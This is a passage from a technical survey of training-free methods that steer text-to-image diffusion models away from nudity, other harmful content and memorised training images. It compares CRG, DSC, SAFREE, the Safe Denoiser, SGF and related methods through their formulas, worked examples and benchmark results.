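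A filter of this kind can leave a harmless prompt almost unchanged, because it removes little from a prompt far from the subspace. But this depends on the choice of phrases. Choi and colleagues list 17 that SAFREE uses for sexual content, including "Sexual Orientation", which many harmless prompts could touch on. The analysis of the prompt also stays fixed throughout sampling, so the filter doesn't respond if the picture develops towards nudity despite the filtered text. SAFREE is also slower than negative prompting, taking 4.67 seconds per image in Choi and colleagues' measurements.

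### Concept Removal Guidance

Concept Removal Guidance (CRG), the method of Choi and colleagues, keeps the direction of negative prompting but calculates a new weight at every step. To do so, it estimates how strongly the unwanted concept is present in the developing picture. Let ε_n be the noise prediction for the negative prompt. The basic quantity is a difference between two squared distances:

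‖ε_p − ε‖² − ‖ε_p − ε_n‖²

This quantity is positive when the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the prediction for the unwanted concept than to the prediction without a prompt. Choi and colleagues derive it from KL divergences. Its average over images generated for the user's prompt, summed over the steps with suitable weights, approximates the logarithm of how many times more probable those images are under the negative prompt than under no prompt.

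The presence estimate P combines values from earlier steps with the current value, which gets a weight of k/2. The current value serves as a look-ahead because it reflects the denoiser's estimate of the finished picture. To check the estimate, the researchers compared a whole-image version of it with scores from the nudity classifier NudeNet and found a strong positive correlation.

If P is at or below a threshold τ, the sampler leaves the prediction alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change to ε_p that brings P down to τ. Finding this change is easy because P is linear in ε_p: when the squares are expanded, the two ‖ε_p‖² terms cancel. The slope of P is k(ε_n − ε), so the shortest way down is straight back along ε_n − ε. The new prediction is

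ε_p − ω (ε_n − ε), with ω = (P − τ) / (k ‖ε_n − ε‖²)

For example, suppose the predictions are points in a plane, with ε at (0, 0), ε_n at (1, 0) and ε_p at (0.8, 0.5). The squared distances from ε_p to ε and ε_n are 0.89 and 0.29, a difference of 0.6. With k = 2, τ = 0 and no earlier steps, P is 0.6 and ω is 0.3. The prediction moves to (0.5, 0.5), which is equally far from ε and ε_n. The second coordinate, which is unrelated to the unwanted concept, stays the same.

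In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues multiply ω by 1.8 because this removes the concept more reliably. The sampler then overshoots the threshold, so the change is no longer the smallest possible. Even without the multiplier, the method minimises the change in the noise prediction, which may not produce the smallest visible change in the image.

The threshold τ controls the trade-off between blocking unwanted images and preserving image quality. On the MMA-Diffusion adversarial prompts, lowering τ from 45 to 0 cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 21.4 to 7.9 per cent, but FID on COCO prompts rose from 31.16 to 52.05. At τ = 0, the sampler also corrects many pictures that contain nothing unwanted. Raising the multiplier from 1.4 to 2.2 at τ = 30 cut ASR much more, from 41.7 to 8.3 per cent, while FID rose only from 32.47 to 40.43. This fits the design, because the multiplier has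 no effect on steps where P is below the threshold.

### Entanglement

Negative prompting, SLD, SAFREE and CRG all work best when the unwanted concept has a direction of its own. But it often shares part of its direction with something the user wants, which researchers call entanglement, so suppressing one harms the other.

Removing an unwanted feature from an embedding also removes part of a wanted feature if their directions overlap. Let w and u be directions of length 1 for the wanted and unwanted features, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. An embedding that contains both equally is w + u. Removing everything along u leaves w − ρu, whose component along w is 1 − ρ². If the features are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the wanted feature is unchanged. At ρ = 0.5, 75 per cent of it is left, and at ρ = 0.8 only 36 per cent is. A weaker correction would keep more of w but leave some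 of u in the picture.

In the breakfast experiment, for example, Koulischer and colleagues used "Kids playing football" as the unrelated negative prompt for a prompt about a medieval feast. In one case, negative prompting removed all the people from the hall, probably because of the word "Kids".

Training data can also tie features together. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts of the form "japanese body" for 50 countries. On average, 35 per cent of the images showed explicit nudity, but more than 75 per cent of those for Japan did. Of the 100 images that best matched "japanese body" in LAION, the collection of web images from which the model's training data came, 90 were explicit. With the strong setting of SLD, the figure for Japan fell to 12 per cent and the average to about 9 per cent. Prompts that had produced more nudity without SLD still tended to produce more with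 it, with a correlation of 0.52.

When guidance removes an artistic style, the measured effect on other styles can depend on the judge. Choi and colleagues used CRG to remove the style of Van Gogh while trying to keep those of Picasso, Warhol, Caravaggio and Rembrandt. With GPT-4o as the judge, recognition of Van Gogh fell from 80 to 10 per cent, and recognition of the other four fell from 90 to 78 per cent. When 30 people did the same task, recognition of Van Gogh fell from 84 to 26 per cent, while recognition of the others went from 80 to 82 per cent. The drop for the other styles under GPT-4o may therefore partly reflect the model's difficulty with slightly altered pictures.

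AI judges also gave different results when CRG removed Brad Pitt's face from SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model. After the removal, one judge recognised four other actors 76 per cent of the time, down from 93, while another recognised them 96 per cent of the time, down from 100.

Listing more concepts makes overlap with wanted features more likely. When Choi and colleagues suppressed both nudity and violence, FID on COCO prompts was 43.15, compared with 36.05 for nudity alone and 37.63 for violence alone. Suppressing only nudity left most violent content in place, with ASR on one set of violent prompts falling only from 99 to 87 per cent.

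### Decoupled Safety Control

*Decoupled Safety Control* attributes many failures to using one description for several purposes. In SLD, for instance, the safety list defines what to avoid, helps detect it, and sets the direction of steering. When wanted and unwanted features overlap, a description that defines the unwanted content well can still steer the image poorly.

The proposed method, Decoupled Safety Control (DSC), is an addition to SLD or SAFREE. At each step, the program first computes the ordinary SLD or SAFREE step and then chooses one of three routes:

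- Suppress applies a further correction at full strength.
- Balance applies the correction after taking out most of what it shares with the wanted prompt.
- Release adds nothing, which leaves the ordinary SLD or SAFREE step, not an unsteered one.

DSC chooses a correction mainly by comparing angles between directions. For each possible correction, it calculates how well the correction matches the current evidence of unsafe content and how well it preserves the direction of the wanted prompt. It also measures entanglement, the cosine between the correction and the direction to be preserved, with negative values set to zero. DSC rejects a correction if its entanglement exceeds 0.56, if it preserves too little of the prompt, or if it applies to too small a part of the picture. It then takes the remaining correction that best matches the unsafe evidence. If none remains, it releases.

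The directions w and u from above can illustrate the balance route. At ρ = 0.5, subtracting u would reduce the wanted feature by 0.5. DSC first removes a share of the overlap equal to 0.5/0.56, or 89 per cent. Subtracting the adjusted correction then reduces the wanted feature by only 0.05, but it also removes less along u, 0.78 instead of 1. The program then rescales the correction, within narrow limits, to match the strength of the original safeguard. In the last 28 per cent of the steps, it gradually weakens the correction by up to 85 per cent.

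The researchers tested the stages by replacing them one at a time with SAFREE's default behaviour. With all stages in place, ASR on the MMA-Diffusion prompts was 16.7 per cent. Every replacement raised it, to between 39.4 and 49.2 per cent, and replacing the control of strength and timing raised it most. Without DSC, SAFREE's ASR was 60.1 per cent. These results support the design as a whole, but the test didn't measure image quality, so it can't show which stages protect harmless pictures.

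### The shared nudity benchmark

*Decoupled Safety Control* reports results on a benchmark for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that follows the protocol Kim and colleagues used for the Safe Denoiser. The benchmark has three sets of prompts designed to defeat safeguards: 79 from Ring-A-Bell, 116 from UnlearnDiff and 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion. An attack counts as successful if NudeNet gives the image a nudity probability above 0.6. The benchmark also measures quality on benign prompts, using FID and CLIP score with 10,000 COCO captions. Every method uses the same sampler with 50 steps.

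| Method | Ring-A-Bell ASR | UnlearnDiff ASR | MMA-Diffusion ASR | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.962 | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| SLD | 0.481 | 0.629 | 0.881 | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SAFREE | 0.278 | 0.353 | 0.601 | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SLD + DSC | 0.089 | 0.060 | 0.169 | 32.68 | 28.65 |
| SAFREE + DSC | 0.025 | 0.137 | 0.167 | 20.95 | 30.36 |

SAFREE beats SLD in every column. SLD raises FID by more than 11 points and fails to block 88 per cent of the MMA-Diffusion attacks, whereas SAFREE barely changes FID. In SLD's original paper, the maximum setting raised FID by only 4.3 points, but that test used a different sampler and 30,000 captions, so the two increases are not directly comparable.

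Adding DSC greatly reduces ASR for both methods. The Ring-A-Bell results come from only 79 images, so the ASRs of 0.025 and 0.089 represent 2 and 7 successes. On the MMA-Diffusion set, which is large enough for firmer conclusions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for SAFREE with DSC is 14.5 to 19.0 per cent, far below the ASR for SAFREE alone. Five PhD students, who didn't know which method had produced each image, judged 13.1 per cent of the MMA-Diffusion images from SAFREE with DSC to be unsafe, and 15.3 per cent of those from SLD with DSC. The low ASRs therefore aren't just due to NudeNet missing unsafe images.

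The effect on image quality is less clear. SAFREE with DSC has a better FID than the unsteered model, but its CLIP score is one point lower, and FID can improve for reasons other than better pictures. Adding DSC to SLD also improves FID but lowers the CLIP score further. DSC therefore seems to lose some of the prompt's meaning even where FID improves.

The gains are smaller on CoPro, a broader test that covers seven categories such as violence, self-harm and hate. A classifier flagged 22.3 per cent of unsteered images as inappropriate, 15.3 per cent with SAFREE, and 8.8 per cent with SAFREE and DSC together. Human judges flagged 13.0 per cent with SAFREE alone and 10.7 per cent with both. Adding DSC therefore lowered the rate by 2.3 percentage points in the human ratings, about a third of the 6.5-point drop measured with the classifier.

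#### Where Concept Removal Guidance fits

Choi and colleagues tested CRG on the same model, but with different sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts and only 1,000 COCO captions. Their FID compares steered pictures with the unsteered model's pictures, so it measures how much steering changes the pictures, not how close they are to real photographs. Their results are therefore in a separate table, where the Ring-A-Bell column shows one of their three prompt sets and SLD is at its maximum setting.

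| Method | Ring-A-Bell ASR | MMA-Diffusion ASR | FID from unsteered images | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.895 | 0.949 | – | 31.10 |
| SLD | 0.685 | 0.885 | 62.59 | 29.31 |
| SAFREE | 0.368 | 0.611 | 55.79 | 31.11 |
| Negative prompting | 0.168 | 0.453 | 51.74 | 30.49 |
| CRG | 0.021 | 0.164 | 36.05 | 30.85 |

Despite its theoretical faults, plain negative prompting stops more attacks here than SLD or SAFREE and changes benign images less, as measured by FID. SAFREE keeps a better CLIP score, however. CRG improves on negative prompting in every column but takes 4.80 seconds per image instead of 3.20.

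Part of this success may come from the choice of words. Choi and colleagues chose their negative prompt by measuring which terms were most present in images from two of the test sets, including MMA-Diffusion. When they instead used eight words suggested by the chatbot Grok, CRG's ASR on MMA-Diffusion rose from 16.4 to 27.1 per cent and its FID rose from 36.05 to 40.17. This ASR was still less than half that of SAFREE, which was 57.0 per cent even with the selected words.

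The two tables report similar MMA-Diffusion results for the methods they share (0.601 and 0.611 for SAFREE, 0.881 and 0.885 for SLD), so their other results on it can be roughly compared. CRG, at 0.164, and the two versions of DSC, at 0.167 and 0.169, protect about equally well. CRG lost 0.25 points of CLIP score compared with the unsteered model, and SAFREE with DSC lost 1.02, which suggests that CRG follows benign prompts more faithfully. Since the caption sets differ and the FID values measure different things, only a joint test could settle which method reduces image quality less.

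### Newer models and internal activations

Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022, don't always carry over to newer models. Stable Diffusion 3 uses flow matching and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. With this model, Choi and colleagues found an ASR of 48.6 per cent on MMA-Diffusion without steering, 13.1 per cent with SAFREE, 9.0 per cent with negative prompting and 2.4 per cent with CRG. But CRG's advantage in image quality nearly disappeared. Its FID was 35.46, compared with 35.83 for negative prompting and 37.13 for SAFREE, and SAFREE had the best CLIP score.

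CRG also needed new settings for the newer model. The weight k rose from 16 to 1,024, and the threshold fell from 30 to 0. A developer who adds CRG to a new generator therefore has to tune it again, using both harmful and harmless test prompts.

DSC improved protection by a similar amount on Stable Diffusion 3. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports that adding DSC to SAFREE cut ASR on the Ring-A-Bell prompts from 27.8 to 3.8 per cent. As on the older model, FID improved, from 22.99 to 17.54, but CLIP score worsened, from 31.24 to 30.82.

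Another method, activation steering, changes a transformer's activations, the arrays of numbers it passes from layer to layer. A developer runs the network on prompts with and without the unwanted concept and takes the average difference in activations at some layer as the concept's direction. During sampling, the program subtracts part of that direction from the activations. This resembles SAFREE's filter, but it acts inside the denoiser, where the activations depend on the developing picture as well as the text. The program can be set to apply the correction only when the activations resemble those of unwanted prompts. This spares most benign prompts, but when a prompt triggers the correction, it also weakens any wanted feature that shares the direction. A direction found in one model can't simply be copied into another, because the two networks may represent the same concept with different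 numbers.

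## Steering away from example images

A list of words covers only what its author thought to include. Kim and colleagues point out that a model can reproduce a protected work even when the prompt neither names nor describes it, so a text filter has nothing to remove. Their example is the prompt "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings", from which Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes a Barbie in the style of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. They gave their sampler four versions of the painting, dating from 1893 to 1910, as a negation set. The resulting pictures still showed Barbie but no longer looked like Munch's work. Kim and colleagues later used the same four paintings with another method, Safety-Guided Flow, and got a similar result. Both papers show sample pictures for this one prompt and give no success rate.

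The adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion produce nudity without explicitly asking for it, which helps explain why SLD fails to block 88 per cent of them. A method that compares the developing picture with example images doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt.

Examples have the opposite weakness. The word "weapon" covers every weapon, but ten photographs of rifles may do nothing about swords.

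### What a negation set must contain

To estimate the unsafe denoiser, a developer needs a sample that covers the variety of unwanted images the model would make. Kim and colleagues found that protection improved as they used more examples.

For their nudity tests, they ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, the 4,703 user prompts that Schramowski and colleagues used to test SLD. As the negation set, they kept 515 images to which the classifier NudeNet gave a nudity probability above 0.6. They also used NudeNet, with the same cut-off, to determine whether an attack had succeeded. The negation set therefore contains the kind of nudity that NudeNet detects, which may make the method look more effective than it is.

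A broader test, covering violence, hate and other categories, used a random 3,000 of the 4,703 I2P images because there wasn't enough computing power to use them all. In the SLD test, classifiers flagged only 39 per cent of the unsteered images from I2P prompts, so more than half of this negation set may have been harmless. Steering away from harmless images can lower image quality without adding protection.

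Kirchhof and colleagues found that images with nearby latents tend to share colours and composition. If the negation set includes a nude on a red sofa, it might therefore also push the sampler away from clothed people on red sofas.

### SPELL

SPELL (short for "sparse repellency"), the method of Kirchhof and colleagues, puts a ball of radius r around each example z_k in the latent space. At every step, the program measures the distance d_k from the denoiser's estimate D(x_t) to each example. If the estimate lies inside a ball, the program moves it straight out from the centre to the surface. The total change is

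Δ = Σ_k max(0, r/d_k − 1) (D(x_t) − z_k)

Suppose r is 60, the radius used to shield the ImageNet training images, and the estimate is 45 away from one example. The factor is 60/45 − 1, or one third. Multiplying the vector of length 45 by this factor moves the estimate by 15, to a distance of 60. At a distance of 60 or more, the factor is zero and the safeguard has no effect on the sampler.

If no two balls overlap, the finished latent can't lie inside any of them. The estimate can be in only one ball at a time, and the correction moves it to the surface of that ball, which touches no other ball. At the last step, the corrected estimate becomes the finished latent. The guarantee covers only distance, not how often each allowed image appears, so images that would otherwise have landed in a ball may cluster just outside it.

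The guarantee fails when balls overlap, because the pushes can cancel. Say two examples are 90 apart, so their balls of radius 60 overlap. An estimate halfway between them is 45 from each. One example pushes it 15 to the right and the other pushes it 15 to the left, so it stays where it is, inside both balls. An estimate 40 from the first example and 50 from the second moves 20 away from the first and 10 back, so it ends up 50 from the first and 40 from the second.

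The pushes cancel completely only if the estimate lies exactly on the line between the examples. Elsewhere, both pushes also have a sideways part, and these parts add up. Kirchhof and colleagues say they saw no such problem in practice, even with 1.2 million examples. They suggest merging overlapping balls, or looking for a direction that leads out of all of them, though this would be slower. Overlap can also make the push too strong. In the first case above, two nearly identical examples would move the estimate by 30 instead of 15, so removing duplicates from the set is worthwhile.

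The radius r has no natural scale, and the researchers tuned it separately for each model when they tested SPELL as a way to make outputs more varied. In those tests, SPELL treated the model's earlier images as the negation set. To choose r, the researchers measured the distances between unsteered latents and tried 16 radii, from zero to twice the median distance. The chosen values ranged from 20 for Latent Diffusion to 200 for Stable Diffusion 3. For some models they also multiplied the push by 1.6, which gets the estimate out of the ball sooner but can make the sampling path more erratic.

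A ball is a natural way to define which images are too close to a given photograph, but it works poorly for nudity because pictures of nudes can differ in almost every other respect.

### The Safe Denoiser algorithm

The Safe Denoiser of Kim and colleagues tries to approximate the exact correction. It estimates the unsafe denoiser as a weighted average of the N examples:

Ê_unsafe = Σ_n w_n x⁽ⁿ⁾, with w_n = q(x_t | x⁽ⁿ⁾) / Σ_m q(x_t | x⁽ᵐ⁾)

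Here q is the Gaussian density of the noisy image given the clean one, so the examples most likely to have produced x_t get the largest weights. Because the weights add up to 1, duplicate examples don't strengthen the push through this average, whereas they do in SPELL.

The numerator of the exact weight β* contains the density of noisy unwanted images, which the program estimates as the average of q over the examples:

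β(x_t) = (1/N) Σ_n q(x_t | x⁽ⁿ⁾)

The denominator would require the same calculation over all allowed images. For Stable Diffusion, that would mean going through billions of training images at every step. Kim and colleagues replace everything except β(x_t) with a constant η, which they tune by experiment:

E_safe ≈ D(x_t) + η β(x_t) (D(x_t) − Ê_unsafe)

When combined with SLD or SAFREE, the method also sets β to zero if it is below a threshold, so that pictures far from the examples stay as they are. With a threshold of zero the method corrects every picture, and with a very high one it corrects none. A value in between worked best.

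The program they ran contains two more substitutions, which Kim and colleagues spell out in the Safety-Guided Flow paper. It measures distances from the estimate D(x_t) instead of from x_t, and it replaces q with a kernel, a measure of similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²))

The width σ stays fixed while the noise level falls. The experiments use σ = 3.15 and η = 0.33 with SAFREE, and σ = 1.0 and η = 0.03 with SLD.

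#### What survives of the theorem

We can test these substitutions on the one-pixel example, in which black (−1) is allowed and white (+1) is unwanted. The negation set is a single white pixel, so the estimate of the unsafe denoiser is exact and all the error comes from the weight. For both approximations, we choose η so that the weight is correct at a noisy value of 0.5, and we set the kernel's width to 1. The correct denoiser is −1 in every row.

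| Noisy value | Exact weight | Weight with q | Weight with kernel | Denoiser with q | Denoiser with kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.136 | −1.02 | −1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.302 | −1 | −1 |
| 2.5 | 16.5 | 0.111 | 0.976 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

At 2.5 the pixel is almost certainly turning white, but the weight with q is lower than at 0.5 because 2.5 is an unusual noisy value even for a white pixel. It indicates white only because it is far more unusual for a black one, and that information was in the denominator. The weight with the kernel does rise, but it can't exceed η because the kernel never exceeds 1. Both versions leave the pixel nearly white. In a full run, earlier steering might keep the pixel from reaching 2.5, so the table exaggerates the damage somewhat.

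The sampler still moves away from an average of the most similar unwanted examples, and in the kernel version the weight grows as the image approaches them. But the result is no longer guaranteed to be an average of allowed images, and the allowed images no longer keep their relative proportions.

Text prompts create another gap between the theorem and the program. The published formulas correct the prompt-free estimate and then add CFG, but the safe distribution depends on the prompt. Even with SAFREE's filter, 60 per cent of the MMA-Diffusion prompts produce unsafe images, so the exact weight for an average prompt would be about 1.5 at the start of sampling, while the program's weight is at most 0.33. Kim and colleagues describe the method as steering "toward theoretically safe distributions", which is true of the theorem but not of the program. They acknowledge that the method needs tuning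 and assumes plenty of unsafe examples.

### Safety-Guided Flow

Safety-Guided Flow (SGF), the method of Kim and colleagues, starts from a distance between two probability distributions called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With the kernel above, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. SGF treats the current estimate D as a distribution concentrated at one point and compares it with the negation set y_1, …, y_N. The squared MMD is

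E(D) = k(D, D) + (1/N²) Σ_i,j k(y_i, y_j) − (2/N) Σ_i k(D, y_i)

The first term is always 1 and the second depends only on the examples. Increasing E therefore just means reducing the average similarity between the picture and the examples. To do this, the sampler adds λ∇E(D) to the estimate, where λ sets the strength and

∇E(D) = (2/σ²) Z (D − Σ_i w_i y_i)

Z is the average of k(D, y_i) over the examples, and w_i is each example's share of the total similarity.

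The Safe Denoiser program uses the bracket as its direction and ηZ as its weight. With the same fixed kernel and no threshold, the two corrections are therefore identical if λ = ησ²/2. This equivalence holds only for the program, because the exact weight β* has a denominator that depends on the allowed images, and the potential E contains no such term.

The methods still behave differently in practice, because SGF recalculates the kernel's width at every step. It chooses the width so that the similarity is 0.05 at the typical distance to a few of the nearest examples. With a fixed width, the push nearly vanishes once a picture is far from all the examples, but SGF's kernel widens as the picture moves away, so the push shrinks only in inverse proportion to the distance. SGF also has no threshold, so even harmless pictures get a small push.

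The link with SPELL is much looser. For one example at distance d, the length of SGF's push is

λ (2d/σ²) exp(−d²/(2σ²))

SGF's push is zero at the centre of the ball, greatest at distance d = σ, and then shrinks without reaching zero. SPELL's push is r − d, which is greatest near the centre and zero from the ball's radius r onwards. Kim and colleagues choose the width σ so that the two pushes are equal at one distance, then switch off SGF's push outside the ball.

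A condition in their appendix shows that even this match isn't always possible. With r = 60 and d = 45, SPELL's push is 15. With λ = 1, SGF's push at that distance is at most 0.033, whatever the width σ, so λ must be at least 459 to match SPELL. With λ = 459 and σ = 31.8, the two pushes are equal at a distance of 45, but at a distance of 10 SPELL's push is 50 and SGF's is only 9. SPELL's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to SGF.

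### Results with 515 negative images

Both papers use the shared nudity benchmark for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same 515 negative images. The table shows each method added to SLD or SAFREE.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell ASR | UnlearnDiff ASR | MMA-Diffusion ASR | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 0.481 | 0.629 | 0.881 | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 0.354 | 0.526 | 0.481 | 36.59 | 29.10 |
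| SLD + SGF | 0.228 | 0.353 | 0.297 | 36.83 | 28.13 |
| SAFREE | 0.278 | 0.353 | 0.601 | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 0.127 | 0.207 | 0.469 | 22.55 | 30.66 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 0.051 | 0.164 | 0.423 | 23.73 | 30.36 |

On Ring-A-Bell, adding the Safe Denoiser to SAFREE lowers ASR from 0.278 to 0.127, and adding SGF lowers it to 0.051. These rates represent only 22, 10 and 4 unsafe images, so the larger MMA-Diffusion set is more informative. On that set, the Safe Denoiser blocks 132 more attacks than SAFREE alone. SGF blocks another 46, a difference only just larger than chance would explain.

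The gains are largest for SLD on MMA-Diffusion, where SGF lowers ASR from 0.881 to 0.297. This fits the idea that images help most when a prompt's wording reveals little about the unwanted content. But Decoupled Safety Control, which also builds on SAFREE, reached 0.167 on the same prompts, so example images are not the only way to stop these attacks.

FID hardly changes for SLD and improves for SAFREE, while the CLIP score falls in every case, most for SLD with SGF. Kim and colleagues also tested the 475 longest I2P prompts to check whether steering spoiled complicated scenes. An automatic aesthetic score was 6.03 with SAFREE and 5.94 with the Safe Denoiser added, a small difference compared with the spread between images.

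#### Other harms and Stable Diffusion 3

The improvement is smaller on CoPro, the test with seven categories of harm. Using the 3,000 randomly chosen negative images, Kim and colleagues lowered the average score for inappropriate content from 0.223 to 0.187 without any text-based safeguard. When they added their method to SAFREE, the score fell only from 0.153 to 0.144. It improved for harassment and self-harm but worsened for illegal activity, from 0.144 to 0.161, and for shocking content, from 0.150 to 0.159. The negation set was unfiltered, which may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that illegal activity has no typical look for an average of examples to capture.

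On Stable Diffusion 3, the Safe Denoiser reduced the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 0.304 (24 unsafe images) to 0.203 (16), compared with 0.278 (22) for SAFREE. FID improved slightly, from 23.15 to 22.54, and the CLIP score fell from 31.46 to 31.15.

#### Computing time

Comparing latents with a few hundred examples takes little time because it needs no extra run of the image network. Kim and colleagues found that the Safe Denoiser added 0.02 seconds to the 3.18 seconds Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes per image, and SGF added 0.04. With SAFREE and a negation set of 3,200 images, the Safe Denoiser added 0.07 seconds, while SGF added 0.48 because it has to sort the distances to find the nearest examples.

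#### Tests by other researchers

Later tests cast doubt on the size of these gains. Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, reran SAFREE and found a Ring-A-Bell ASR of 0.088 instead of 0.278. That is lower than the 0.127 reported for SAFREE and the Safe Denoiser together. Their unsteered model also scored lower, at 0.747 instead of 0.797, but that difference is far too small to explain SAFREE's lower ASR.

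In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) reran all three combinations with a different judge, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. It sorted images into safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and irrelevant, where irrelevant means the picture no longer shows what the prompt was about. Their safety rate counts safe and partly unsafe images, so higher is better.

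| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 45.6% | 64.1% | 35.9% |
| SAFREE | 83.5% | 87.3% | 75.4% |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 81.0% | 90.1% | 73.5% |
| SAFREE + SGF | 84.8% | 92.3% | 77.6% |

By this measure, the Safe Denoiser adds nothing to SAFREE on two of the three sets, and SGF adds between one and five percentage points. The judge is more lenient than NudeNet, because it counts a partly unsafe image as a success for the safeguard. Leniency alone is unlikely to explain the small gains, since the safety rate would rise if example images often turned full nudity into partial nudity. The sampler was also different, and η and the kernel width may need retuning for a new sampler.

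### Pushing only part of the image

Kil and colleagues' method, Example-Based Spatial Guidance, steers only the parts of the image that look unsafe. A developer divides an unwanted concept into families, which for sexual content might be naked bodies, sexual acts and suggestive poses. Each family has a few unsafe phrases, some example images, and safe counterparts such as "clothed person".

At each step, the program subtracts the prompt-free noise prediction from the prediction for the user's prompt and from the prediction for the unwanted concept. If the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors exceeds a threshold, steering starts and stays on for the rest of the run.

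The program then has to find the unsafe regions. Inside the image network, attention scores measure how strongly each location in the latent responds to a phrase. The program computes these scores for the unsafe phrases and again for the example images, takes the higher of the two, and assigns each location to the family with the highest score. This gives a mask M_f for each family f, with values between 0 and 1. The new noise prediction is

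ε_CFG + s Σ_f M_f (d_f,safe − d_f,harm)

where ε_CFG is the ordinary guided prediction and s is the strength. The directions d_f,safe and d_f,harm lead from the prompt-free prediction to the predictions for the safe and unsafe phrases. For a nude on a beach, the push would go from "naked body" towards "clothed person" where the body is, and leave the sea alone.

Despite the method's name, the example images only help to locate the problem, and the steering itself comes from words. Removing the images still lowered the average safety rate on 420 I2P prompts covering seven kinds of harm, from 73.6 per cent with both phrases and images to 65.0 per cent with phrases alone. For self-harm, which prompts often suggest indirectly, the rate fell from 58.3 to 35.0 per cent.

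SAFREE reached 54.5 per cent on these prompts. Adding the Safe Denoiser raised this to 57.6 per cent, while adding SGF lowered it to 49.5. When the researchers used each method to suppress all seven harms at once, SAFREE fell to 41.9 per cent. Adding the Safe Denoiser raised that to 50.0, a clearer benefit from example images than in the nudity tests. Example-Based Spatial Guidance stayed at 73.1 per cent.

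On the nudity sets, Kil and colleagues' method had a safety rate of 96.2 per cent for Ring-A-Bell and 84.2 per cent for MMA-Diffusion. It also changed benign images less than SAFREE did, with an FID from the unsteered images of 6.31, compared with 8.96. Kil and colleagues also designed the scoring, so it matters whether the judge agrees with people. The judge matched human labels in 82.6 per cent of cases overall and 93.0 per cent for sexual content, though the second figure comes from only 43 images.

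### Feedback from vision-language models

Tan and colleagues' Modular Energy Steering also uses the partly formed image but needs no example images. A developer lists unwanted concepts, and a pretrained model that links images with words checks for them during sampling.

At each step, the program decodes the current estimate into pixels and passes the image to CLIP or to a larger vision-language model. CLIP compares the image with 17 words related to nudity and with 100 everyday words such as "apple" and "bed". With the larger model, the program asks a yes-or-no question: does the image contain nudity or sexual content? Either method produces a score ℓ, which the program treats as the log-odds that the image is unwanted and converts to a probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−ℓ)). If p is above 0.5, the program adds some fresh noise and subtracts a multiple of ∇ℓ, with a strength proportional to p.

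This is close to the exact correction, ∇ log(1 − u). If ℓ were the true log-odds that the finished image will be unwanted, then u would equal p, and the exact correction would be −p∇ℓ. The main difference is that the judge scores a blurry average of possible pictures instead of the finished one. Even so, Tan and colleagues found that both judges could separate unsafe from safe prompts early in sampling.

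On Stable Diffusion 1.4, steering with CLIP gave an ASR of 0.101 on Ring-A-Bell and 0.155 on MMA-Diffusion. With the larger model, the rates were 0.013 and 0.115, well below those for SAFREE with SGF. Tan and colleagues report a lower MMA-Diffusion rate for SGF, 0.297, when it is combined with SLD. FID on COCO prompts rose only from 20.50 to 20.73 with CLIP and to 21.11 with the larger model, probably because the program changes a picture only when p exceeds 0.5.

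The feedback slows image generation because the program has to run a second model and calculate its gradient. On the graphics card used in the tests, an image took 4.01 seconds without steering, 6.70 with CLIP and 10.32 with the larger model.

Image quality suffered much more on Stable Diffusion 3. Steering with CLIP cut ASR on MMA-Diffusion from 0.639 to 0.137, but FID on COCO prompts nearly doubled, from 29.04 to 56.26, although Tan and colleagues call the change slight. They also noticed that steering sometimes adds a high-frequency texture to images, and suspect that the correction pushes the sampler off its normal path.

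## Keeping memorised training images out

Unlike nudity, which a vision-language model can recognise in a partly generated image, copying cannot be detected from the image alone. A safeguard needs either the original for comparison or some sign of memorisation in the network's predictions.

### Which resemblances count as copying

A memorised image resembles a training image more closely than a shared subject or style would explain. Two night photographs of the Eiffel Tower, or two pictures in the style of Van Gogh, can differ in composition and details. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) also distinguish copying a distinctive composition from the ordinary likeness between pictures of the same subject in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*.

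Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) distinguish two types of copy in *You Don't Need All That Attention*. In verbatim memorisation, the model produces an image nearly identical to a training image when given that image's original caption. In template memorisation, the output stays close to the training image but varies in details that don't affect its meaning. For example, when Joo and colleagues added "Robot" or "Old" to the prompt for a book cover, Stable Diffusion kept producing much the same cover.

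Copies can also be partial, like the Getty watermark. *TACO* (Gu, Wang and Wang, 2026) shows an interior whose wall colour changes with the starting noise while the copied content stays in place. Partial and template copies overlap, because a template copy often repeats only part of the training image exactly.

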